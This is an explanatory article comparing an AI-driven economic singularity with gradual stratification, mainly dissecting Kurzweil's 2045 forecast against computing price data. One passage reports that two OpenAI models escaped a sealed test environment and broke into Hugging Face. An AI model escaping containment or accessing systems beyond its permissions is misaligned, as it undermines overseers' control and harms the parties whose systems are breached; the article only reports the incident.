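# Would AI bring an economic singularity or gradual stratification? Kurzweil's 2045 forecast and its rivals

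## What do "singularity" and "stratification" mean here?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical change, usually caused by artificial intelligence (AI), that happens so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. Stratification is a lasting division of people or countries into layers with unequal wealth, income, power or access to AI, which one generation passes on to the next. Some forecasters expect AI to cause an abrupt economic break within a few decades, while others expect it to divide people slowly, perhaps over a century, into those who own AI and those who do not.

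"Singularity" is the harder of the two words to define. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature. Many writers use several at once, so two people can agree that a singularity is coming and expect quite different things.

### Where the word comes from

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological progress is in *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value goes to infinity. Near an essential singularity, the function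 comes as close as one likes to every possible value. Ulam does not say whether they meant the phrase in this technical sense.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

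In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to greater-than-human intelligence, which he considered its essence. He thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

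### Four senses of "singularity"

Vinge himself used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), illustrated this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it does. By the same reasoning, nobody can foresee what minds smarter than ours would do. But a weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict who will win. Similarly, some large quantities, such as total output, may be quite predictable even when the details are not.

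The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" in the merger sense. He expects human brains to join with machine intelligence around 2045. Vinge had already listed something similar as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence, through interfaces so intimate that the user and computer together count as superhuman. But Kurzweil predicts dates by extending smooth curves of technical progress, and Yudkowsky pointed out that doing this past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the strong form of Vinge's claim, which holds that such forecasts are impossible.

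A mathematical singularity is a date at which some quantity in a model goes to infinity. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a simple example in *The Singularity* (2010). Computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physics forbids this because energy is finite, but he thinks speed and intelligence might still rise to the physical limits. Sandberg found almost nobody who believes in a literal infinity, but he warned against dismissing the whole subject for that reason. A curve that goes to infinity can fit well for a while, and the infinity is then a sign that some other process must take over before that date.

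In the economic sense, a singularity is a sharp acceleration in the growth of output. It doesn't require infinite output or computers implanted in people's brains. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year and doubles in a little over 23 years. Economists who write about "explosive growth" usually mean growth about ten times faster, often 30% a year in world output. At that rate, output would double in under three years and multiply by about 700 in 25 years, compared with about two at today's rate.

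These four leave out Good's intelligence explosion because it is a proposed cause of the economic break. Chalmers and much of the AI industry today treat it as the core meaning of "singularity". But an intelligence explosion could happen without the economic break, or long before it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) argues that even if the explosion were rapid inside the laboratories, daily life could take far longer to change, because companies have to redesign how they work and people have to learn when to trust the systems.

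### Three kinds of growth

Much of the confusion over dates comes from growth curves that look alike at the start. The table follows three hypothetical quantities that each start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

| Year | Constant exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
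| 30 | 8 | 128 | no value |
| 40 | 16 | 32,768 | no value |

Under constant exponential growth, a quantity doubles at a fixed interval, say every ten years, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. Under double exponential growth, the growth rate also grows exponentially, so the quantity might double once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. It eventually outruns any ordinary exponential, but it is still finite in every year.

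In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half. These intervals add up to twenty years, when the quantity would become infinite, so the column ends there. Chalmers's self-accelerating computers follow this pattern. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is his claim that each generation of tools speeds up the making of the next. In the form Sandberg quotes, it describes double exponential growth, which does not become infinite at any date, including 2045.

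### What "phase transition" adds

Some writers prefer the term "phase transition", which in physics means a switch between regimes once a threshold is passed. Water on a stove stays liquid until it reaches 100°C, then starts turning to steam. A bigger flame heats it faster, but it also boils on a low flame, so the speed of heating doesn't determine whether the change happens.

Yudkowsky describes the intelligence explosion as a switch of this sort, comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission sets off, on average, more than one further fission. Suppose that each improvement to an AI system leads to 0.9 further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then produces about nine more in total before the process dies out. If the figure is 1.1 instead, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements, even if the individual steps get no quicker.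 This small change carries the process across a threshold, and an observer who had seen only its behaviour below the threshold would have little idea of its behaviour above it.

A change of regime can also take a long time. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Masoud Makrehchi (2025) argues that history contains no true singularities, only phase transitions, which he describes as rapid but still governable. His own examples fit "governable" better than "rapid". Writing took centuries to spread. The Industrial Revolution raised growth above its pre-modern limits, which is as clear a change of regime as economic history offers, but it came in waves over many decades. People who lived through it could have not noticed the change.

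Makrehchi suggests a usable test for whether AI has entered a new regime. Researchers use simple formulas, called scaling laws, to predict how well an AI model will perform from the computing power and data that go into it. As long as these formulas keep working, AI remains in its old regime, however fast it improves. If they failed abruptly across many areas, that would be evidence of a new one.

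### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said this on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, also announced that the singularity had come.

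Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that Altman was wrong. They take two conditions from Vinge's definition, that a machine repeatedly improves itself and that its intelligence exceeds ours. On the first, they observe that a model's internal settings are fixed once its training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and people have to start a new training run to get a smarter one. They say the second condition makes no sense because there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake humans. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

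The first argument is weaker than it looks, because Good's machine had only to design a better successor, not rewire itself while running, and a model with fixed settings can help to do that. The argument's point that people set the process going does count against Altman. Axios supports it, reporting that in August 2026 humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, although parts of the loop were beginning to run without them. The second argument, if it holds, would refute Altman and also make Vinge's singularity impossible to recognise at any date. It would not affect the economic sense, since output can be measured whether or not intelligence can.

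Press coverage of Altman's remark suggests that the term lacks a precise meaning, though Riemer and Peter write that it has one. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) of ABC News took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) of Fortune contrasted him with Kurzweil and recalled Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", which described a gradual change that people absorb as routine. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defined the word. He tried several meanings and found none that made the claim true. He wrote that people can still switch the systems off, have not merged with them, and can still see some way into the future.

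Altman has since moved the date. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman put humanity "on the eve of the singularity" on a podcast released on 6 December 2026. Altman also said that gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year, may fall while the quality of life rises a great deal, because AI will make so many things cheap. Statisticians try to adjust output for falling prices, so the effect might be smaller in the adjusted figures. Still, someone who expected explosive growth and someone who expected GDP to shrink could both have agreed with what Altman said in July.

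### Stratification

Inequality is a gap at one moment. It becomes stratification when the gap persists and people's place in it passes to their children. Imagine two countries where the richest fifth earn ten times as much as the poorest fifth. In one, a child from the poorest fifth has a one-in-five chance of ending up in the richest fifth, which is what pure luck would give. In the other, the chance is one in fifty. Incomes in a single year would look the same in both countries, but only the second is stratified.

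New technology often produces the temporary kind of gap. The first programmers to work well with AI may earn very high wages for some years, until enough others learn to do the same. A large shareholding in the company that owns the AI can produce a more lasting gap, because the owner can leave the shares to heirs, who can keep earning income from them. Access to AI may also be more equal than ownership. A cleaner and a billionaire may use the same chatbot, even if only the billionaire owns part of it. Makrehchi notes that in past waves of computing, use spread quickly to almost everyone while production stayed with a few firms.

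Economists use a few standard measures to study these questions. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, mainly as wages. The capital share is the part that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, software and company shares. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as machines, replaces another, such as workers. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using about 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about one half; if they use about 20% more, it is about two. When the elasticity is below one, the two inputs are complements and cheaper machines raise the labour share; when it is above one, they are substitutes and the capital share rises.

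Stratification depends on who owns capital and whether it stays in the same families. A high capital share alone is not enough. If every household owned the same amount of capital, all national income could go to capital and nobody would be in a lower layer.

### Two questions, four outcomes

How fast AI changes the economy and who gets the proceeds are separate questions, though writers often conflate them. Makrehchi describes the economic side of a singularity as a break in which productivity and wealth concentrate at unprecedented rates, so his definition assumes an unequal distribution as well as a rapid change. Vinge, too, expected the approach of the singularity to make productive work "the domain of a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He may have been right, but rapid change doesn't have to have that result. Change could be fast or slow, and the proceeds could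 be concentrated or widely shared, so a choice between a sudden singularity and slow stratification covers only two of four possible outcomes.

If world output grew by 30% a year and every adult held an equal stake, which nobody could sell, in a public fund that owned most AI companies, the change would be fast and its gains shared. Even if wages fell to a small share of national income, a family without a job would grow richer as fast as its neighbours. If output grew just as fast but a few thousand families and two or three countries owned the data centres, chips and land, everyone else would live on shrinking wages or on payments that the owners could stop. A child's economic position would then depend on what the parents owned.

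In a slow and shared outcome, AI might add half a percentage point to annual growth as hospitals, schools and small firms learn to use it, with wages rising in step. The change would be so gradual that it would be hard to date to a particular decade.

In the slow and stratified case, growth stays near 3%, and capital's share of national income rises by two percentage points a decade, from 40% to 60% over a century. Families that bought shares early pass them down from one generation to the next, and most great-grandchildren of people who owned nothing in 2026 would still own nothing in 2126. No single year would look like a turning point.

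## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2045?

Ray Kurzweil dates the singularity, by which he means the merger of humans and machines, by forecasting the price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated how much computing would match all human brains combined, then projected that the world would produce a billion times that much in 2045. That date holds only if computers improve at an accelerating rate. At the steady pace of Moore's law, the same reasoning gives a date near the end of the century.

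### From Moore's law to a wider law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, later the chairman of the chip maker Intel, put the interval at twelve months in the mid-1960s and two years in the mid-1970s. Strictly, the law covers only how many transistors fit on a chip, not its cost or speed.

Kurzweil instead tracks price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. It improves faster than the transistor count because several gains multiply. By his figures, the average price of a transistor halved about every 1.6 years. Transistors also became faster as they shrank, since electrons had less distance to travel, so the cost of one transistor switching once halved about every 1.1 years. He combines such gains to get from Moore's two-year doubling time to about one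 year. One of his own examples shows slower improvement. Between the multimillion-dollar machine he used as a student in 1967 and a $2,000 computer of 2004, he found that speed per dollar doubled about every 18.5 months. He adds that also counting gains in memory and software would shorten the interval.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) traced the trend back to long before the chip. He plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 famous calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. He sorted them into five technologies: electromechanical punched-card machines, like those used in the 1890 US Census; relays (switches operated by electromagnets), used in wartime codebreaking machines; vacuum tubes, as in the computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election; separate transistors; and chips. Moore's law covers only chips, but price-performance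 rose through all five technologies. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 depends on the price-performance of computing doubling in less and less time. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the 49 machines Kurzweil plotted make a line that bends upward. Their price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000.

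Kurzweil explains the growth in computing power with his law of accelerating returns, which has two feedback loops. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, which by itself gives ordinary exponential growth. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it, which speeds up the work. In his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil credits this second loop with making the growth double exponential.

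Kurzweil applies the law to every evolutionary process since the first cells, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticises him for treating the trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. He also uses this wider version of the law to predict that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, a claim quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). This prediction assumes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. There is no agreed unit for overall progress, but that doesn't affect the 2045 date, which he calculates from computing alone.

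Luke Muehlhauser, in *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, suspected him of choosing examples that fit and leaving out the many technologies that don't follow his law. The speed record for a crewed jet, for example, dates from 1976, and Concorde, the supersonic airliner, stopped flying in 2003. Flying has become safer and cheaper since then, but if Kurzweil may switch to a measure that improved whenever another stalls, no evidence could count against his law. The same worry applies, more mildly, to the 49 machines. Famous computers tend to be the ones that were unusually good for their time, and only a few represent each early technology, so the early doubling times are rough. Price-performance has undoubtedly risen hugely overall, but the exact shape of the bend is much less certain.

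### How much computing equals a brain?

To compare computers with people, Kurzweil needed a figure for the brain's speed in calculations per second. He used three estimates, each scaled up from one small part of the nervous system.

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on a piece of the retina that detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. From his work on robot vision, he estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this piece of retina, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second (1 followed by 14 zeros) for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts, who builds models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ calculations a second. The brain regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of its neurons, which also gives a total of about 10¹⁴.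 A University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, gave an estimate of 10¹⁵.

To be cautious, Kurzweil used an estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations a second for one human brain. He multiplied this by ten billion people, more than were alive in 2005, and got 10²⁶ calculations a second for the whole human race.

Kurzweil thinks the three estimates corroborate each other because they are so close. But all three assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation per gram or per cell as the part researchers had already modelled. Researchers tend to model the simplest parts first, so all three estimates could be too low for the same reason. His own figure for simulating every neuron in detail is 10¹⁹, a thousand times higher than the one he used.

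### The calculation

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, or ten human brains' worth. He also expected the world's yearly spending on computing to rise from over $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030. At that price, a year's spending would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. He didn't count this as the singularity because he thought it would not yet expand human intelligence deeply enough. He expected $1,000 alone to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s.

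| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Calculations per second in one year's production | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times as much |

That was enough, in his view, for "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", and he set the date at 2045.

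This calculation gives the year in which factories would produce a certain quantity of hardware, which they could do without people merging with machines. But *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him as defining the singularity by a merger that multiplies human intelligence a billionfold. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives another definition, that machines will redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced humans can't follow. The calculation doesn't include this self-improvement either.

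### How fast would computers have to improve?

The computing that $1,000 buys has to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings. If the rise starts in 2032 and takes 13 years, price-performance must double about every five months. Kurzweil gave a far slower pace elsewhere in the same year, saying that information technology doubles every year and so improves by a factor of a billion in thirty years. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he allowed for acceleration and said 25 years.

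The next table changes only the doubling time in Kurzweil's figures. It starts in 2032, when a year's production of computing power equals that of all human brains, and gives the years when annual production would be a thousand, a million or a billion times as large.

| Price-performance doubles every | A thousand times | A million times | A billion times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.2 months | 2036 | 2041 | 2045 |
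| 12 months | 2042 | 2052 | 2062 |
| 16 months | 2045 | 2059 | 2072 |
| 24 months | 2052 | 2072 | 2092 |

Kurzweil's 2045 date does not follow from Moore's law at a constant pace. Doubling every 16 months would reach the billionfold threshold around 2072, and doubling every two years, as Moore predicted, would reach it around 2092.

Kurzweil assumed that the pace of improvement in computing would itself increase. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he fitted a double exponential curve to the twentieth-century machines. For any year Y, the computing that $1,000 buys is 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11). The doubling times below follow from that formula.

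| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2032 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 10 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Even on this accelerating curve, the doubling time would not fall to five months until the 2080s. In 2045, $1,000 would buy only about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ that the calculation requires. Kurzweil says in the appendix that $1,000 will match the human race "around the year 2049", so the book has two dates for the same event.

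The curve is also inconsistent with the starting figure, since it gives about 10¹⁹ for 2032, over a hundred times the 10¹⁷ in the calculation. Kurzweil most likely chose 10¹⁷ to be cautious, because he adds that special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet could raise it to 10²⁰. Starting at 10¹⁹ requires less growth, but a steady doubling every 16 months would still not reach the threshold until about 2063, and a doubling every two years would take until the late 2070s.

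The difference between 2045 and 2049 hardly matters in a forecast of this kind, but if the acceleration doesn't continue, the date moves by decades. Kurzweil's explanation for the acceleration is also hard to reconcile with his calculation. He attributes it to growing spending on computing, yet he assumes that spending stays at $1 trillion a year from 2030 to the mid-2040s. In his own model, constant spending produces only ordinary exponential growth.

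Errors in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing matter much less. If a brain needs ten times as much computing as he thought, computers need 3.3 more doublings to reach the same threshold. That takes a little over three years if they double yearly, under seven years if they double every two years, and about two years on his fitted curve in the late 2040s. Kurzweil himself says an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the singularity by only about eight years, and one a billion times too low by about 21.

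Kurzweil is right that when computing power grows rapidly, even a large error in the brain estimate shifts the forecast date only slightly, but slower growth makes the shift larger. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold error shifts the date by twenty years.

### Why a billion?

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, questions Kurzweil's choice of threshold. If the machines built in a single year in the early 2030s are together as capable as all of humanity, that ought to be disruptive already, without waiting for a billion times as much. The billionfold threshold might mark a point by which something dramatic should surely have happened, but 2045 would then be the latest plausible date rather than the expected one.

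Kurzweil hasn't kept to the billionfold figure either. Elsewhere in the 2005 book he describes the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence by a factor of trillions, and by 2024 he was predicting a millionfold gain, still in 2045. At one doubling a year, lowering the threshold from a billion to a million should bring the date forward by ten years. Slower progress in hardware could cancel that out, but an exact cancellation would be quite a coincidence. It seems more likely that the date no longer depends on the calculation.

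AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares a stock with a flow. His 10²⁶ for humanity counts every living brain, while his figure for machines counts only one year's production. If production doubles every year, all the computers ever built add up to about twice the latest year's output, so counting them would bring the threshold forward by only about a year.

A more serious gap in Kurzweil's argument is the step from computing capacity to intelligence. He argues that machines will outdo brains of equal capacity because they can share what they learn, remember accurately and always run at full power. These advantages are real, but AI Impacts observes that they do not by themselves make a machine better overall. A warehouse full of chips with poor software could perform any number of calculations per second and still be of little use.

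### Can the growth last?

Exponential growth usually stops. Rabbits released into a new habitat multiply until they run short of food, then their numbers level off, forming a curve like a stretched S. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies such curves, argues that growth in nature generally follows them, so an apparent exponential is only the early part of an S. doc.surf's *technological singularity* lists him and Gordon Moore among those who doubt that a singularity will happen.

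The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but can never exceed 1,000. After five years it is at 31, while an exponential would be at 32. After ten years the figures are about 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are 970 and 32,768.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that when one nears its limit, engineers move to another, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. For example, engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors when they could not shrink the tubes any further. He also thinks that fixed resources don't limit technology the way a fixed food supply limits a rabbit population, because each generation of tools adds to the resources for making the next.

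The history of computing partly supports Kurzweil. Price-performance kept rising through four changes of technology, which a critic looking only at vacuum tubes would not have predicted. But four is a small number of cases from which to infer a law. The 2045 date also requires a successor to the chip to arrive on time and then improve faster than chips ever did.

Bess makes a similar objection to the wider law in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. He thinks the reasoning soon becomes absurd if twenty years' worth of progress takes fourteen years, then seven, and so on.

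Energy may be a tighter limit than Kurzweil allows. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each of the 10³⁵ calculations per second in the mid-2040s erased just one bit, the computers produced in a single year would draw nearly 300 trillion watts, about fifteen times the power humanity now uses. Kurzweil's answer is reversible computing, in which a machine keeps its intermediate results and so erases almost nothing. The principle is sound and engineers have demonstrated it on a small scale, but ordinary computers still erase bits all the time. Reaching the billionfold threshold therefore requires a different kind of computer as well as cheaper computing.

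### Software and the date of 2029

Kurzweil separately predicts that AI will match human intelligence by 2029. His test is the one the mathematician Alan Turing proposed, in which a judge holds conversations by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass it by then.

He derived this date from separate estimates for hardware and software. He expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of one brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by around 2020. Extending the trend for ordinary processors gave him 2025, which he brought forward to around 2020 by counting special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet. The fitted curve in the appendix gives 2023. He allowed about another decade after 2020 for the software, which leads to the end of the 2020s. All three hardware dates fall before 2029, so the forecast depends mainly on the decade for software, which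 cannot be derived from trends in computing prices.

Kurzweil supported this claim with evidence from brain science. He expected engineers to scan the brain, work out the methods each region uses, and write programs that do the same. He reported that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and that researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen regions. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

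Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this part of the argument in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three ways they saw to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in science, and they saw signs of the reverse. They called the obstacle a "complexity brake". In the passage The Dish quotes, they argue that the brain gets harder to understand as we learn more, because each closer look reveals more variation among its parts.

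Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book and had ignored its arguments. One of them is that the brain's design must be compact because it is encoded in the human genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, which compress to between 30 and 100 million because much of it is repetition. A description that short can't specify each of the brain's hundred trillion connections. It must contain simpler rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly, so researchers would only have to find those rules. In the cerebellum, for example, the same basic wiring pattern occurs billions of times.

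This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we would have to copy every connection, but it doesn't show that the rules are easy to find. A genome works inside a living cell, whose chemistry carries out much of the process without written instructions, and the brain it builds then learns from years of experience. Even a short program can be very hard to work out from its results. Faster scanning doesn't settle the matter either, because doubling a scanner's resolution doesn't necessarily double our understanding. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never converts the growth he describes in brain research into a number of years, so nobody can check whether software would keep pace with hardware. Better measures of progress in neuroscience might settle the dispute.

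Both Kurzweil and Allen gave too little weight to building intelligent software without copying the brain. The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from huge amounts of text and other data, and brain scans contributed almost nothing to their development. This weakens Allen's objection, because slow progress in brain science need not hold AI back. But it also means Kurzweil's stated reason for expecting the software by 2029 was largely wrong, even if the date turns out to be right.

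The sixteen years between his two dates are also hard to explain. If machines match human intelligence in 2029, Good's intelligence explosion might follow well before 2045. The singularity would come after 2045 if the hardware arrived on schedule but the software needed to make full use of it took longer than Kurzweil expected.

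## How has Kurzweil's forecast fared so far?

As of late 2026, Kurzweil's forecast looks good on machine intelligence but poor on the price of computing. His 2029 date for human-level AI, which other researchers once laughed at, now looks plausible. But a dollar buys about one five-hundredth of the computing that his fitted curve implies, and the gap is growing. He still expects humans to merge with AI by 2045, though that process has barely started.

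### Has computing become as cheap as he expected?

Kurzweil fitted a curve to twentieth-century machines and projected from it that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, which is his estimate for one human brain. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) checked this against the price-performance data in Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which extend to a Google chip of 2023. In those data, $1,000 of 2023 hardware delivered about a hundredth of the projected calculations per second.

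The latest measurements are from Epoch AI, a research organisation. It estimated how much computing power buyers got from 24 kinds of AI chip in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, then divided that by what they paid, adjusted for inflation. Average computing power per dollar rose about 49% a year, which means it doubled every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years).

To compare this with Kurzweil's curve, we can count a calculation as one operation on eight-bit numbers, the short, imprecise numbers that AI programs often use. This is generous to Kurzweil, since many of the older machines on his chart worked with longer numbers. Epoch AI's figures then imply that $1,000 bought about 7 × 10¹³ calculations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.75 × 10¹⁴ at the end of 2025. Kurzweil's curve gives 1.2 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ for the same dates, so the shortfall grew from about 170-fold to about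 570-fold. The chips of late 2025 provided roughly as many calculations per dollar as the curve gave for 2017.

Correcting for inflation since 2005 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two, and using the best chip instead of the average one would narrow it by about a factor of two and a half. Kurzweil also hoped for an extra boost from special-purpose chips, but these figures already include it because AI chips are special-purpose.

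### Is the doubling time getting shorter?

The 2045 date depends on an accelerating pace, so the trend in the doubling time matters more than any single year's shortfall. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 blog post, defends Kurzweil's curve and puts its doubling time in 2023 at 0.93 years. A former chip designer replied with figures that show a slowdown, in which the cheapest computing available took six years from 1997 to improve a hundredfold, nine years to do so again, and then eleven. The table converts these intervals into doubling times and adds Epoch AI's result. The last column gives the doubling time on Kurzweil's curve in the middle of each period.

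| Period | Measured doubling time | Kurzweil's curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997–2003 | 11 months | 14 months |
| 2003–2012 | 16 months | 13 months |
| 2012–2023 | 20 months | 12 months |
| 2023–2025 | 20 months | 11 months |

The first three rows track the best value available at the time and the last tracks average purchases, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the doubling time has clearly not fallen since the 1990s, and it has probably risen. An older Epoch AI analysis found doublings every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. The newer study's slightly shorter time of 1.7 years is weak evidence of acceleration, because the two studies measured different things and 2.07 is within the newer study's margin of error.

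Performance per dollar also improves in spurts. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Kurzweil's forecast would look correct if judged only on 2025.

A longer record gives a steadier estimate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years and launch prices about every five years, so speed per dollar doubled about every two years. Part of this gain will be hard to repeat. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once in 2017. Together these made the chips roughly ten times faster at such work. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, but the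 newest chips already handle four-bit numbers, so designers can't halve it many more times.

The 2023 post answers, much as Kurzweil would, that a short period shows only one S-curve flattening. It gives two predictions for 2030, a tenfold improvement if growth was exponential and something like a thousandfold if it was accelerating. Exponential growth implied an improvement of about 2.5 times between early 2023 and the end of 2025, and accelerating growth implied about 15 times. Epoch AI's figure for that period is 2.5. A new technology could still close the gap with the accelerating path, but the later it arrives, the larger the gap it would have to close.

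Price-performance would have to double about 39 times from its late-2025 level to reach Kurzweil's 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. Reaching it by 2045 would require a doubling every six months. At 1.7 years per doubling, it would happen around 2092, or between about 2081 and 2116 given Epoch AI's margin of error. At the same rate, his milestone for the early 2030s, 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000, would come around 2041.

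Total computing power has grown much faster than this because buyers have spent much more. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Since each dollar also bought more, the computing power sold per quarter grew about fortyfold, doubling roughly every six months. Kurzweil's forecast requires that pace, but it can't last if it depends on spending growing this fast. If spending kept rising at the same rate, it would equal the world's entire economic output by about 2032.

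### Will AI match human intelligence by 2029?

In 2002, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with each of four candidates, three people and one computer. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

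These rules exclude the quick successes that make headlines. In 2014, after reports that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, Kurzweil tried the chatbot and was not impressed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

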